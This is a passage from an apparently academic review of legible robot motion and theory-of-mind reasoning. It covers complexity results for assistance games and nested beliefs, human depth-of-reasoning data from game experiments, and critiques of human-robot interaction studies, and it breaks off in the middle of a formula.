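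In one maze with three goals, the onlooker could see only one row of cells. On its way to the left-hand goal, the robot returned several times to the leftmost visible cell before moving on. These repeated appearances raised the literal observer's belief in the left-hand goal. The route scored −3.59, compared with −4.12 for the shortest route.

The problem with the highest complexity class in this literature involves no probabilities. In *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018), a robot's actions produce signals, and an observer lists all the situations that fit them. A legible plan reaches the robot's goal and leaves at most a chosen number of goals on the observer's list, while a plan meant to hide the goal must leave at least a chosen number. For example, a robot might be assembling either a chair or a table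 while the observer can see only what type of part it is holding. To show that it is making a chair, the robot should start with the seat, because legs could belong to either.

Kulkarni and colleagues proved that deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete. Ten yes-or-no facts about a workshop allow 1,024 situations, and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, different lists of situations that the observer might consider possible. The robot may have to go through a huge number of these lists to reach a suitable one. The difficulty comes from keeping track of what she considers possible, and the nesting goes no deeper than in ordinary legible planning.

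This problem is not necessarily harder than Lepers and colleagues' in every practical sense. Kulkarni and colleagues measure the input by the number of facts and set no limit on the length of the plan, whereas Lepers and colleagues list every state and fix the number of steps. Kulkarni and colleagues' observer also receives the signals only after the plan has ended, so their model leaves out how early she can recognise the goal.

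### When only one side has a secret

An assistance game is a special case of a decentralised POMDP, and it should be easier to solve than the general problem, which is extremely hard. Only the person has private information, and both partners see every action, so if they also agree on the starting probabilities, the person always knows what the robot believes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the game into a POMDP for a single agent. This agent is a coordinator that knows what the robot knows but not what the person wants. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule that assigns an action to each possible goal. In a kitchen, the rule might be to add bread if the person wants a sandwich and tomatoes if they want soup. The coordinator needs a belief about the person's goal, but it doesn't need beliefs about anyone's beliefs.

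The drawback is the number of rules. If the person has $|A^H|$ possible actions, the robot has $|A^R|$, and there are $|\Theta|$ goals, the coordinator has to choose among

$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|}\,|A^R|$$

options at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the coordinator doesn't need to try all these rules. The person knows her goal, and during planning the program knows how the robot would respond to each of her actions. It can therefore work out her best action for each goal directly:

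$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s, a^H, a^R, s')\,\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

Here $\alpha_\sigma(s)$ is the value of a robot plan $\sigma$ in state $s$, which includes the person's goal. The plan begins with the robot's action $a^R$ and continues with $v(a^H)$ if the person does $a^H$. $R$ is the reward, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $T$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$. Taking the maximum over $a^H$ replaces the search through the rules, so only $|A^R|$ options remain. Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal and that the time and memory needed for each step fall by a factor of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$.

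They tested this on a cooking game with two ingredients, in which each partner could add either ingredient or do nothing.

| Recipes | Coordinator's options per step | Standard method | Malik and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
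| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the standard method hadn't finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds. Malik and colleagues also applied the idea to approximate methods, and one of the games they solved had about 10¹⁰ states. To allow for a person who makes mistakes, the maximum can be replaced with an average over the person's likely actions.

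The extra calculation improved the results. In another version of the cooking game, the optimal pair always made the right dish. When the person acted as if she were alone and the robot interpreted her accordingly, they failed up to half the time. In a test with three ingredients and four recipes, the partners succeeded more than 90% of the time when she chose her actions to signal to the robot, even if she made mistakes. When she acted as if she were alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time, or about 40% if she also made mistakes.

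The same shortcut should work in theory when the roles are reversed, as in legible motion, because the robot knows its goal and a program can find the robot's best motion for any given way the person might respond. But the method produces a plan for both the robot and the person, and engineers can program only the robot to follow its part.

Even with this saving, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider general assistance games too slow to solve while a robot is working. Their one-round method applies only when the person can reveal every goal at no extra cost. Its running time is

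$$O(|\Theta|\,|A^H|\,|A^R|)$$

which means that it grows in proportion to the number of goals and to each partner's number of actions. With ten goals and 20 actions each, the product is 4,000, while the coordinator would have about 2 × 10¹⁴ options at every step. The method also detects when a game doesn't qualify. The formula leaves out the work of planning for each goal as if the robot already knew it, which can be substantial in a large environment.

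### Is the nesting to blame?

Psychologists and philosophers have long suspected that nested beliefs, such as "I think that you think that I think", are what make reasoning about other minds so demanding. Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018) tested this mathematically in *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*. In their problem, an observer knows an initial situation, including what people believe about each other, watches a series of events, and must decide whether a given statement about someone's beliefs is true at the end. They proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete.

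Their model represents a situation as a set of possible worlds, with links between the worlds that a person can't tell apart. An event can have several alternatives. If Anne moves a marble from a basket to a box while Sally is out of the room, one alternative is that the marble moved and the other, which Sally believes, is that it stayed. The update pairs each world with each alternative that could happen in it. An event with two alternatives can therefore double the number of worlds, and 20 such events can turn one world into more than a million.

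Van de Pol and colleagues then asked which features of the problem, if kept small, would make it manageable. Limiting the depth of nesting doesn't help, because the problem is already NP-hard for a single agent and a statement with one level of belief. Limiting both the number of events, $u$, and the number of alternatives per event, $e$, does help, because the running time is at most $e^u$ times a polynomial in the size of the input. Limiting only one of them isn't enough.

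They considered seven features, which can be limited in 128 combinations, and left 14 of these combinations open. Bolander and Lequen (2022) settled those 14 in *Parameterized Complexity of Dynamic Belief Updates*. The problem is manageable for 34 of the 128 combinations, and adding or removing a limit on nesting depth never changes whether it is manageable. The negative results depend on the assumption that P and NP differ and, for some combinations, on a stronger assumption of the same kind. In some combinations, limiting the length of the statement makes the problem manageable. A short statement can't have deep nesting, but replacing the limit on length with a limit on depth in those combinations makes the problem unmanageable again.

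Bolander and Lequen also work through an example in which deep nesting takes very little computation. Two generals have to attack together but can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Each message that arrives adds a level of knowledge, as in Rubinstein's email game. After 100 deliveries, the generals have 100 levels of knowledge, but the model has only 102 worlds.

This is compatible with the earlier count of 8.3 × 10¹¹ beliefs about beliefs, which covers every such belief that someone could hold. Van de Pol and colleagues' observer instead starts with a finite list of worlds that already specifies what everyone believes about everyone else. Extra levels of nesting take a lot of computation when each one adds new possibilities, but not when they only involve working out the consequences of a short list.

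Someone watching a robot arm may well have only a few possibilities to consider. Each time the arm bends, it may be signalling or avoiding a hidden cable. If the explanation can differ between reaches, ten reaches allow 1,024 combinations, but if she assumes it's the same every time, there are only two. Van de Pol and colleagues think it's reasonable to assume that people consider few events and few alternatives at a time, but say this needs testing. An earlier version of their analysis, *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (2016), mentions formal models of psychological tests that needed at most four alternatives per event, but warns that such tests may be simpler than real life. They also point out that a problem can be easy in this mathematical sense but still hard for people, for instance because it overloads their working memory.

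### Three objections to solving the full game

Dragan gives three reasons not to model a person as solving the whole game between herself and the robot. The game is computationally intractable. If the person and the robot want different things, the game also has many equilibria, and finding them all wouldn't reveal which one she was using. Even without these problems, the model would be a poor description of how people make everyday decisions.

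Later work has weakened the first objection, at least for small games where both sides want the same thing. The problem of many equilibria is broader than Dragan suggests, because it can also arise between partners with the same aim, as in Fisac and colleagues' example with red and blue buttons. More computing power wouldn't show which button the person pairs with which object.

Dragan's planners use simpler models, such as a person who takes the robot's plan as given and does what is best for themselves. Legible motion is also a shortcut. Dragan thinks a robot should make itself understood as a result of solving the interaction well, but that this takes more computation than rewarding clarity directly.

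The third objection is about how people reason, so faster methods don't resolve it. A robot could compute the equilibrium perfectly and still mispredict a person who reasons only one step ahead.

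## How many levels deep do people reason?

Only a person who reasons as O1 does can learn anything extra from a robot's straight path. Economists and psychologists have measured how many steps of such reasoning people take, mostly in games against other people. They usually find one or two, but the number varies with the task, the stakes and the players. One or two steps in an economist's game may not be enough to reason as O1 does.

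### Guessing what other people will guess

In one much-studied game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Even if all the others pick 100, a player shouldn't go above 67. If the others have worked this out too, she shouldn't go above 45, and repeating this reasoning lowers the limit to zero. In experiments, the average is typically between 20 and 35.

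Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, explain this by assuming that players stop at different steps. Step-0 players pick at random, so their average is 50. Step-1 players think everyone else is at step 0, and pick 33. Players at later steps think all the others have stopped somewhere below them, and they judge the relative numbers at those lower steps correctly. The share of players at step $k$ follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the average number of steps, $\tau$:

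$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\,\tau^k}{k!}$$

If players take an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning, 22% take none, 33% take one, 25% take two, 13% take three and 7% take more. A step-2 player expects 40% of the players below her to be at step 0 and 60% at step 1. She therefore expects their average guess to be 40 and picks 27.

Camerer and colleagues also fitted the model to games with different rules, such as deciding whether to enter a crowded market. The median of these 60 estimates was 1.55 steps, and the middle half lay between 0.98 and 2.21. In every data set, the model fitted better than the assumption that players are in equilibrium.

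The average varies with the players and the conditions, though. In the number game, it was 3.7 for game theorists and 3.0 for students at Caltech, but 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds and 1.0 for chief executives. In one version, raising the stakes from $1 to $4 roughly doubled it. Players also sometimes reasoned further when the experimenters asked them what they expected others to do. A study that asks people what they think a robot is trying to do could have the same effect, making them seem more like O1 than they would be in a kitchen.

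A player may stop reasoning early because she can't follow the argument further, or because she doubts that the others will. Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023) note that researchers typically attribute early stopping to limited ability, and they propose a way to test this explanation. When people interpret a robot, I expect their beliefs about it to matter at least as much as their ability. For example, a user who could follow O2's reasoning has no use for it if she thinks the arm just takes the shortest path.

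The evidence from other games is mixed. Camerer and colleagues cite Hedden and Zhang's 2002 experiments as evidence of limited thinking, while de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, in *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*, cite them as evidence that people can reason about beliefs about beliefs. In 2012, Goodie, Doshi and Young found deeper reasoning in some settings. But Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge start from the observation that people don't reason this way spontaneously in strategic games, even when it would help them a great deal.

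In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match and the other if they differ. *Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents* finds that many children and adults seem to reason about their opponent's mind in this game. The behaviour of many others fits a simpler strategy that only reacts to the previous round.

### How many steps is O1?

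These counts don't translate directly into the roles in legible motion. If the literal robot A0 is at step 0, then O0 is at step 1, A1 at step 2 and O1 at step 3. If the chain starts with the literal observer instead, O1 is only at step 2. The choice makes a large difference to the share of people who would get as far as O1 under the Poisson formula:

| Average number of steps | O1 is at step 2 | O1 is at step 3 |
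| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 44% | 19% |
| 1 | 26% | 8% |

The bottom row matters because legible motion is a kind of signalling. Camerer and colleagues mention unpublished data from signalling games in which the average was below 1. They suggest that working out what a signal reveals about the sender uses more working memory than comparing payoffs.

The table shows that an average of one or two steps is compatible with most observers being O0. Its percentages do not predict how people will reason about robots, because a step-0 player acts at random, whereas A0 heads for its goal, and people have had far more practice watching others move than playing matrix games.

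Engineers also couldn't settle the matter by testing each user. In *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, Georganas, Healy and Weber found that people's levels were fairly consistent across one family of similar games. In another family, a person's level in one game barely predicted their level in the next, and the ranking of players changed too. Direct measures of strategic intelligence generally didn't predict the levels either.

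### Signalling by moving a token

The Tacit Communication Game is closer to legible motion, because the players cooperate and can communicate only by moving. Each must move a token to a target square on a nine-square grid, but only one player, the actor, knows both targets. He moves first, so his path has to end at his own target and also show the observer where hers is. A legible robot, by contrast, shows the observer where the robot itself is going.

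People are very good at communicating through movement. De Ruiter and co-workers found that pairs succeeded in over 95% of trials when both had tokens of the same shape. The actor typically went to the observer's target, paused there, and then went on to his own. Pairs had more trouble when the actor had to move a circle to show which way a triangle should point. Many actors wiggled the circle between two squares. This couldn't express every direction, but pairs still did better than chance.

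De Weerd and colleagues simulated players who reason at different orders to find out how many levels of reasoning the game requires. A zero-order player only learns which paths have gone with which responses. A first-order observer considers when she would have taken the actor's path herself, and a first-order actor considers how he would respond to that path in her place. Second-order players assume that their partner may be reasoning at first order. The order numbers are lower than in Persiani and Hellström's scheme, partly because these actors can predict where the observer will go without considering what she will believe.

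The next table shows the average number of failed trials before a pair had succeeded with all 56 arrangements of the targets. In this version, actors preferred short paths that passed through the observer's target, much as people do.

| | Zero-order observer | First-order observer | Second-order observer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-order actor | 776 | 7 | 109 |
| First-order actor | 225 | 85 | 13 |
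| Second-order actor | 249 | 0 | 0 |

The pair in the top left does worse than chance. After a mistake, the actor expects the observer to give the same response to that path again, but she has just ruled that response out. Nearly all the failures disappear if she is a first-order observer and asks why he chose the path. Like O1, she then assumes the actor is moving for her benefit.

More depth doesn't always help. With a zero-order actor, a second-order observer fails more often than a first-order one. The actors' preference for passing through her target also matters, since the best pair still failed 49 times when the actors simply preferred short paths.

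De Weerd and colleagues conclude that people consider their partner's perspective from the start of the game, and the high success rate supports this. But that rate doesn't show how many levels deep people reason, because several pairs in the table rarely fail. The instructions also tell players about their partner's goal, so an observer never has to work out whether the path is meant for her. The results are therefore evidence that an observer can act like O1 once she knows she is being addressed, but not that she will do so unprompted.

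### Telling one depth from another

Reference games can distinguish the depths of reasoning more clearly. Suppose there are three figures. The first wears a hat, the second wears a hat and glasses, and the third wears glasses and a scarf. A speaker has one word to show which figure she means. She always picks the most informative word, and tosses a coin if two are equally informative. The table shows how likely a listener is to choose the figure in the second column.

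| Word | Figure | Literal listener | One round of reasoning | Two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Scarf" | Third | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Glasses" | Second | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| "Hat" | First | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |

"Glasses" fits the second and third figures, but a speaker who meant the third would have said "scarf", so the listener can infer the second. "Hat" is harder to interpret. A speaker who meant the second figure could say either "hat" or "glasses" to a literal listener, and would be sure to choose "glasses" only if they expected the listener to do one round of reasoning.

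A single round of reasoning fits the results of Zaslavsky and colleagues' reference game well, which suggests O1, but a mix of people who reason for different numbers of rounds can produce the same average. If a group has two literal listeners for every one who reasons for two rounds, it will pick the first figure after "hat" 67% of the time, just as it would if everyone reasoned for one round. The two cases differ on "glasses", where the mixed group would be right only 67% of the time and a group of one-round reasoners would always be right. Franke and Degen's 2016 work on reference games looked at such differences between individuals.

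A robot's path is harder to use as a test of depth, because in the three-goal example depth changes only the observer's confidence. An O1 who assumes a power of 4 reaches almost the same beliefs as an O2 who assumes a power of 2, whether the path is curved or straight. Someone who is very confident after seeing a curve may be reasoning deeply, or may just think the robot is strict about choosing informative motions.

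Practice doesn't reliably make people reason more deeply. Verbrugge and Mol had people repeatedly play a game in which it helped to use second-order reasoning and to notice when a statement implied more than its literal meaning. Most didn't seem to pick up these skills during the experiment, though some used them from the beginning. Many users might likewise interpret a robot arm's motion the same way after a week beside it as they did on the first day.

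### Are nested beliefs an exception?

Research on stories suggests that people can reason through many more levels. O'Grady and co-workers found in 2015 that people could easily follow surprisingly deep nested beliefs when actors played out the story. If that is right, reasoning about minds would be an exception to the usual limits on recursive thinking, and people could easily manage even O2.

Wilson and co-workers questioned this in 2023, showing that people can answer some deeply nested questions by following only part of the chain, and that they do much worse when they can't use this shortcut.

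*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such shortcut precisely. One example is the question of where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched somebody put the cake in the fridge, and know that the others watched too, that one event settles every layer, and the answer is the fridge. The paper defines the "effective order" of a question as the number of different events that settle its layers, so this question has an effective order of one although it names four people. If Amy later moves the cake to a shelf while nobody is looking, she thinks it is on the shelf but thinks that Ben thinks it is in the fridge. The question of where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is then has an effective order of two.

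The questions were written mainly to test language models, but a small pilot also tested people, who read three stories and couldn't look back at them. People answered 41.7% of fourth-order questions correctly when the questions allowed shortcuts, but only 6.7% when each layer depended on a different event. Memory probably accounts for some of the difficulty, and because the stories were written, we can't tell whether acting them out would have helped. Still, the gap between the two kinds of question suggests that deep nesting doesn't come easily.

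With legible motion, a person can still use the shortcut when she and the robot both watch the same arm and bottles, because most of the layers are then based on events they both saw. She needs to keep the layers separate only when she or the robot has missed something, for example if she moved a bottle while the robot's camera was off.

### Rules that do the same job

People might also reach O1's answer without representing any nested beliefs. *Recipient design in human communication* (Blokpoel, van Kesteren and colleagues, 2012) describes the dispute as it applies to the actor. Classical theories hold that communicators choose their actions by considering what the other person knows and believes. Critics think this takes too much computation for everyday use and that simple rules are enough.

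Buidze, Yao and Gläscher (2025), in *Expectation violations as an effective alternative to complex mentalizing in novel communication*, tested one such rule in the Tacit Communication Game. Their "surprise" actor assumes that people expect a moving object to keep going straight and to head for its own target. It makes unexpected moves to mark the observer's target, then takes a short route to its own. It relies on these fixed expectations and does not model how the observer reasons about the actor.

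Forty people played the observer with the surprise actor and with simulated actors of orders zero, one and two, for 30 trials each. They found the right square 67% of the time with the surprise actor and 78% with the second-order actor, and did significantly worse with the zero- and first-order actors. The surprise actor's mix of paths was the most similar to that of human actors in an earlier study.

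Buidze and colleagues have only weak evidence for calling the two best actors comparable. They report only that the p-value for the difference was above 0.001, so it could still be below the usual threshold of 0.05. Their Bayesian analysis slightly favours a difference, by odds of about 1.6 to 1. People also responded faster to the second-order actor (1.83 seconds versus 2.26), so its more elaborate planning didn't make its paths harder to read.

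The experiment varied the actor's reasoning, not the observer's. An observer could do well with either actor by looking for the square where the token did something odd, or by asking why a cooperative partner would go there. A robot's detour is ambiguous in the same way. A user who has learned that the arm bends toward its target will read a rightward curve correctly without thinking about what the robot expects her to believe.

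A straight path is more revealing because it contains no odd movement. Someone who only looks for unexpected turns has no more reason to favour the centre than O0 does. Bohn and Frank's experiment with toys counts against a rule based only on movement, because the barrier changed people's answers while the animal's turn stayed the same. But people could have changed their answers by considering what the animal could see, which requires a belief about the animal but not about its beliefs.

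A sharper test would change only what the robot believes about the observer. Suppose a curve has an effort of 0.6 in the three-goal example, and the robot always picks the motion with the highest score for O0. Before the robot moves, the observer learns that it isn't going left. In one version, she learns this from an announcement that the robot's planner takes into account. In the other, she learns it privately, so the planner still models her as considering all three goals possible.

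After the announcement, a curve to the right would raise her belief in the right-hand goal too little to be worth the effort, so the robot goes straight to either remaining goal and O1 gives the centre a probability of 0.50. If she had heard the news privately, the robot would still have curved to show her the right-hand goal, so a straight path would make O1 certain of the centre. O0 gives the centre 0.57 in both cases, and a person who follows a rule about odd movements has no reason to change her answer either.

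## Do people read legible robots as communicating?

People work out a robot's goal sooner when it exaggerates its motion, but there is little evidence that they take the exaggeration for a message. In most studies they had no particular reason to, because the experimenters either didn't say why the robot moved as it did or gave some other account of what it was doing. The results therefore mainly show how people interpret legible motion by default. In a few studies, participants knew that the robot might signal, or knew how it chose its moves, but none of these studies included an uninformed group for comparison.

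### Watching a bent reach without an explanation

In 2013, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa compared direct and bent paths toward one of two objects that stood close together. The paths were performed by a simple robot shown as a point on a screen, the robot HERB, and a person. Dragan and Srinivasa later described the experiment in detail. Some of the 432 online participants watched a single video and had to stop it as soon as they knew the goal. The instructions they describe concern only the goal, not the reasons for the motion.

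Participants scored higher the earlier they stopped the video, but got no points for a wrong guess. They averaged 6.75 on the bent paths and 5.73 on the direct ones, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The difference is reliable but small, since path type explained about 2% of the variation in scores.

The bend helped less when the actor was a person. Viewers of the person's bent reach were usually right, but they took longer to answer. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people have firm expectations about how other people move, so even a slightly odd reach makes them less sure of its goal. If viewers had taken the bend for a signal, I would expect it to help at least as much with a human actor, because people often signal to each other this way. However, the experimenters had cropped the person's head out of the video to hide her gaze. This also removed any eye contact, which is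 one way people show that an action is meant for someone else.

With HERB, viewers had less reason to find a bend odd. Other participants rated how well each path matched what they had expected, and HERB's bent reach scored at least as high as its direct one. The five people whom Dragan and Srinivasa asked about this gave practical reasons for the paths they imagined, and none of the reasons involved showing someone the goal. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object on the way. Another thought a robot would be more careful than a person, and a third expected it to move one joint at a time.

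In a later experiment with the point robot, exaggerating the bend in its path more helped at first and then stopped helping. Dragan and Srinivasa then showed 90 people the first half of a path and asked them to guess the robot's goal, rate their confidence, and rate how strongly they believed that the robot was heading for neither object. People who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident than those who saw a moderate bend, and they believed more strongly that the robot was heading for neither object.

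These viewers seem to have looked for another destination to explain the extreme path, as we would expect if they assumed that the robot moves efficiently. Someone who thought that the robot was exaggerating for her benefit could have explained the path without one. However, the experimenters had suggested the possibility of another destination to the viewers, and didn't ask whether the robot might be trying to show them something.

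### The tea study

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had people work beside the physical HERB robot. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to gather the tea ingredients that went with that colour. Participants could start as soon as they guessed which cup the robot was reaching for. Each of the 18 participants worked with direct motion, legible motion, and motion from a planner that only avoids collisions, which made the arm twist and turn.

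The experimenters told participants that they were testing three "programs". They chose this word so that people wouldn't look for differences in the motion. In the practice round, the robot always moved directly, which would have encouraged people to expect efficient reaches.

When the cups stood close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with direct motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. But they didn't finish the whole task significantly sooner. The videos showed that some guessed the right cup early but then hesitated and looked back at the arm to check, which suggests they didn't completely trust its motion.

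The study also came close to asking whether people saw a signal. Participants rated four statements about legibility, and two of these were about the robot's reasoning and purpose:

- "The robot can reason about how to make it easier for me to predict" its target.
- The robot "was trying to move in a way that helped me figure out" its target.

The average rating for the statement about reasoning was almost the same for legible motion (5.27 on a seven-point scale) and direct motion (5.11). Participants were fairly willing to credit the robot with this ability even when it moved directly. They may have rated it highly simply because it was easy to work with. The paper gives no separate result for the most relevant statement, which was about what the robot was trying to do.

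### Does calling a detour "efficient" mean that nobody saw a signal?

People tended to rate legible motion as slightly more predictable than direct motion, the opposite of what Dragan and colleagues had expected. Some called the legible motion "natural", "direct" or "efficient", and some said, wrongly, that the direct reach was inefficient or had started toward the wrong cup. Dragan and colleagues conclude that because the legible reach made people's work easier, people rationalised it as what they would have expected.

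If this is right, most participants probably didn't see the bend as a signal. People are more likely to suspect communication when a movement has no good practical explanation, as Royka and colleagues found with winding paths, and a reach that looks direct already has one.

But an observer who expects legible motion would also rate it as highly predictable. If she knows that the robot bends its path when two cups stand close together, she expects the bent reach. So we can't tell from the ratings whether a person rationalised the bend or understood it. The comments are better evidence, because someone who understood the bend would be more likely to call it clear or helpful than direct.

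Dragan and colleagues support their explanation with a correlation of 0.91 between ratings of predictability and legibility. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the correlation covers all three kinds of motion, and the twisting reaches scored far lower on both scales. That difference alone would produce a high correlation.

They also ran an online follow-up in which 16 people saw a reach from the practice round, imagined how the robot would move in the test, and chose which of two videos matched. About 70% of the choices were for the direct reach. The reported p-value of 0.0251 is what a one-sided test gives for 22 out of 32 choices, so each person probably chose twice. The test would then treat each person's two choices as independent and so overstate the evidence. The follow-up shows what people expect when they don't need to guess the goal and have no reason to think the robot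 is signalling, so it doesn't show what the people who had worked beside the robot had come to expect.

Dragan and colleagues write that a few participants recognised that the robot was changing its motion to make its goal clearer, but the comments they quote don't quite establish this. One person said that "the wide movements made it easy to identify" the cup, which describes the effect of the movements but doesn't say the robot intended it. Another comment, that it was "almost like the robot was pointing" at the cup, comes closest to describing a signal.

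People talked more openly about the robot's purposes when its arm twisted and turned. One said it seemed to be "playing on purpose", and another that it had "its own agenda". Three people called this motion "exaggerated", although the legible reach was the one the planner was designed to exaggerate. So people looked for intentions behind the robot's movements, but mostly when the movements made their task harder.

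### When people have another account of the robot

Participants in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) could attribute almost any strange movement to the robot still learning. The experimenters told them that the robot was learning from their corrections, although it was following fixed paths. Each of the 60 participants supervised 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the matching hole and could push the arm toward a different target at any time. They also believed that they would earn more money for each success.

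The robot would succeed in either 75% or 25% of its attempts if nobody corrected it, and its motion was legible, direct or misleading. Each of the six combinations had only ten people. Wang and colleagues expected legible motion to help people predict whether an attempt would fail, but found no significant effect. They also found no evidence that legible motion led people to correct the robot earlier.

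One reason may be that people waited so long to step in. With the less competent robot, they usually did so when the arm had covered about 95% of its path, whether it moved legibly or directly, compared with about 85% for the more competent robot. By then, the early information from legible motion made little difference.

The robot's record mattered more. People failed to correct only 3% of the more competent robot's impending mistakes, compared with 11% of the less competent robot's. But they also interrupted 10% of the more competent robot's successful attempts, compared with 2% of the other's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people held the better robot to a higher standard and stepped in at the first sign of trouble.

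This could be a problem for a robot that signals with detours, since a detour may look like the start of a mistake. Wang and colleagues didn't find that legible motion led to more unnecessary corrections, but their groups were small enough that they could have missed a moderate effect. They also didn't ask participants why they thought the arm was bending its path.

Goyal and colleagues instead told 45 participants to imagine that they were inspecting a factory and that the robot was there to monitor them and record the colours of the stickers they used. The participants knew that the study was about their impressions of navigation algorithms, but not what the researchers were trying to find out. They walked back and forth along a two-metre-wide hallway, and each time the robot came toward them from the other end.

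The robot used five methods in turn. One made its destination clear, three showed which side it would pass on, and one was not meant to be legible. The timing column in the table shows how long before their closest approach the robot and the person were on course to pass at a comfortable distance. The last column gives the robot's share of the work of avoiding a collision.

| What the motion conveyed | Competence rating, out of 9 | Clear pass settled | Robot's share |
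| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Destination | 4.62 | 0.08 seconds before | 9% |
| Passing side, fixed at random | 5.05 | 1.22 seconds before | 18% |
| Passing side, adapted to the person | 5.66 | 1.16 seconds before | 19% |
| Passing side, reinforcing the one already emerging | 5.75 | 1.63 seconds before | 23% |
| Nothing in particular | 5.05 | 0.28 seconds before | 14% |

In a study by Goyal and colleagues, people walked more smoothly when the robot showed which side it would pass on. But this didn't significantly change their answers about whether they could quickly tell "where the robot wants to go". The question may have been too easy, since the robot always went to the other end of the hallway. Goyal and colleagues didn't ask how soon people knew which side it would pass on.

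Goyal and colleagues take an earlier clear pass as a sign that the person recognised the robot's intention earlier. But they calculate it from the movements of both the person and the robot, so a robot that swerves early can create a clear pass before the person has noticed anything. The condition where the robot picked its side at random provides better evidence that people responded to it. Without any signal of a passing side, 76% to 81% of encounters followed the usual convention about which side to take. When the robot chose at random, this fell to 51%, so people often gave up their usual side.

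They could have done this without seeing the movement as a message, because a robot that moves to one side of a narrow hallway also blocks that side, like Grice's policeman who stops a car by standing in front of it. In their comments, people praised the robot for "giving me space" or "interacting at the right time". They seem to have thought it was responding to them, which is a step toward seeing its motion as meant for them, but they didn't describe it as telling them anything.

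Goyal and colleagues also tested 45 new participants who listened to a talk and answered questions about it on a phone while walking. These participants still walked more smoothly when the robot reinforced the emerging side than when it wasn't trying to be legible, and the pass became clear 2.35 seconds before the closest point instead of 0.81, but their ratings of the methods no longer differed significantly. The researchers suggest that distracted people respond to simple motion cues at the edge of their attention. It seems unlikely that the participants were also working out what the robot wanted them to think, so the benefit probably doesn't depend on reasoning like O1's.

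### When people know to look for signals

The word "legibility" can obscure whether people know that a robot is addressing them. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) uses it for how correctly people interpret explicit messages that a robot gives before it acts. People who see such a message don't have to work out whether the robot is communicating, but when a robot takes a bent path, working that out is often the hard part.

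Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, prepared people to expect signals by first using a diagram and an example question to introduce the ways a four-legged robot could communicate. The 210 participants then watched short videos and predicted what the robot would do next, such as turn left or let a pedestrian go first. The robot's route stayed the same within each scene, while its signals varied.

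Without a signal, people were right about 14% of the time. This rose to 44% when the robot leaned, crouched or moved its arm, 58% with lights, 82% with speech and 88% with text. But average confidence was slightly lower with body movements (4.2 out of seven) than with no signal (4.7). So people learned a lot from the movements without feeling that they could rely on them. With speech or text, confidence rose above 5.5.

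The result for videos without a signal is odd, because guessing at random among the six possible answers would be right 17% of the time. People who have just learned that a robot signals its turns might take no signal as evidence that it will go straight, much as O1 learns from a missing curve. If the robot then turned, that reasoning would have misled them. Cohen and colleagues don't report which wrong answers people gave, so we can't tell whether this happened. They also didn't test anyone who hadn't heard about the signals.

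People may recognise a bow as a signal more easily than a legible reach, because a robot has less obvious practical reason to bow than to curve its arm on the way to a cup.

Lúčny, Antonj and colleagues (2025) made the purpose of an arm movement just as clear in *Examining the legibility of humanoid robot arm movements in a pointing task*. A humanoid robot called NICO explained the task aloud and demonstrated it. It then moved its hand toward a point on a touchscreen and stopped 60% or 80% of the way there, and 28 students touched where they thought it was heading. On average they were off by 121 mm after the shorter movement and 85 mm after the longer one. They also tended to guess too far to the side, past the target.

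An observer who thought the arm was exaggerating would do the opposite and guess closer to the middle than where the arm seemed to be heading. But NICO's hand moved in a straight line and the students had already seen one complete movement, so they had no reason to expect exaggeration. People can know that a movement is a cue without knowing that someone has exaggerated it to make it clearer.

### Looking for people's beliefs in what they do

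Asking people whether they see a signal may put the idea into their heads. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, tried to infer what people believed about a robot from how those people moved. In their online study, 102 participants steered a character across a grid and had to avoid a virtual robot. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed goal or chased the participant.

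Participants knew which of these strategies the robot would use. Brooks and Szafir described the strategy, let people practise, and asked them where the robot would move next. Anyone who got this wrong had to read the description again. This procedure let Brooks and Szafir compare their estimates with what each person really believed.

Their model assumes that a person usually chooses moves that would work well against the robot she thinks she is facing. For a series of moves $\xi$, the probability that she has the model $m$ in mind is

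$$P(m \mid \xi) \propto P(m)\prod_i \frac{\exp Q(s_i, m, a_i)}{\sum_a \exp Q(s_i, m, a)}$$

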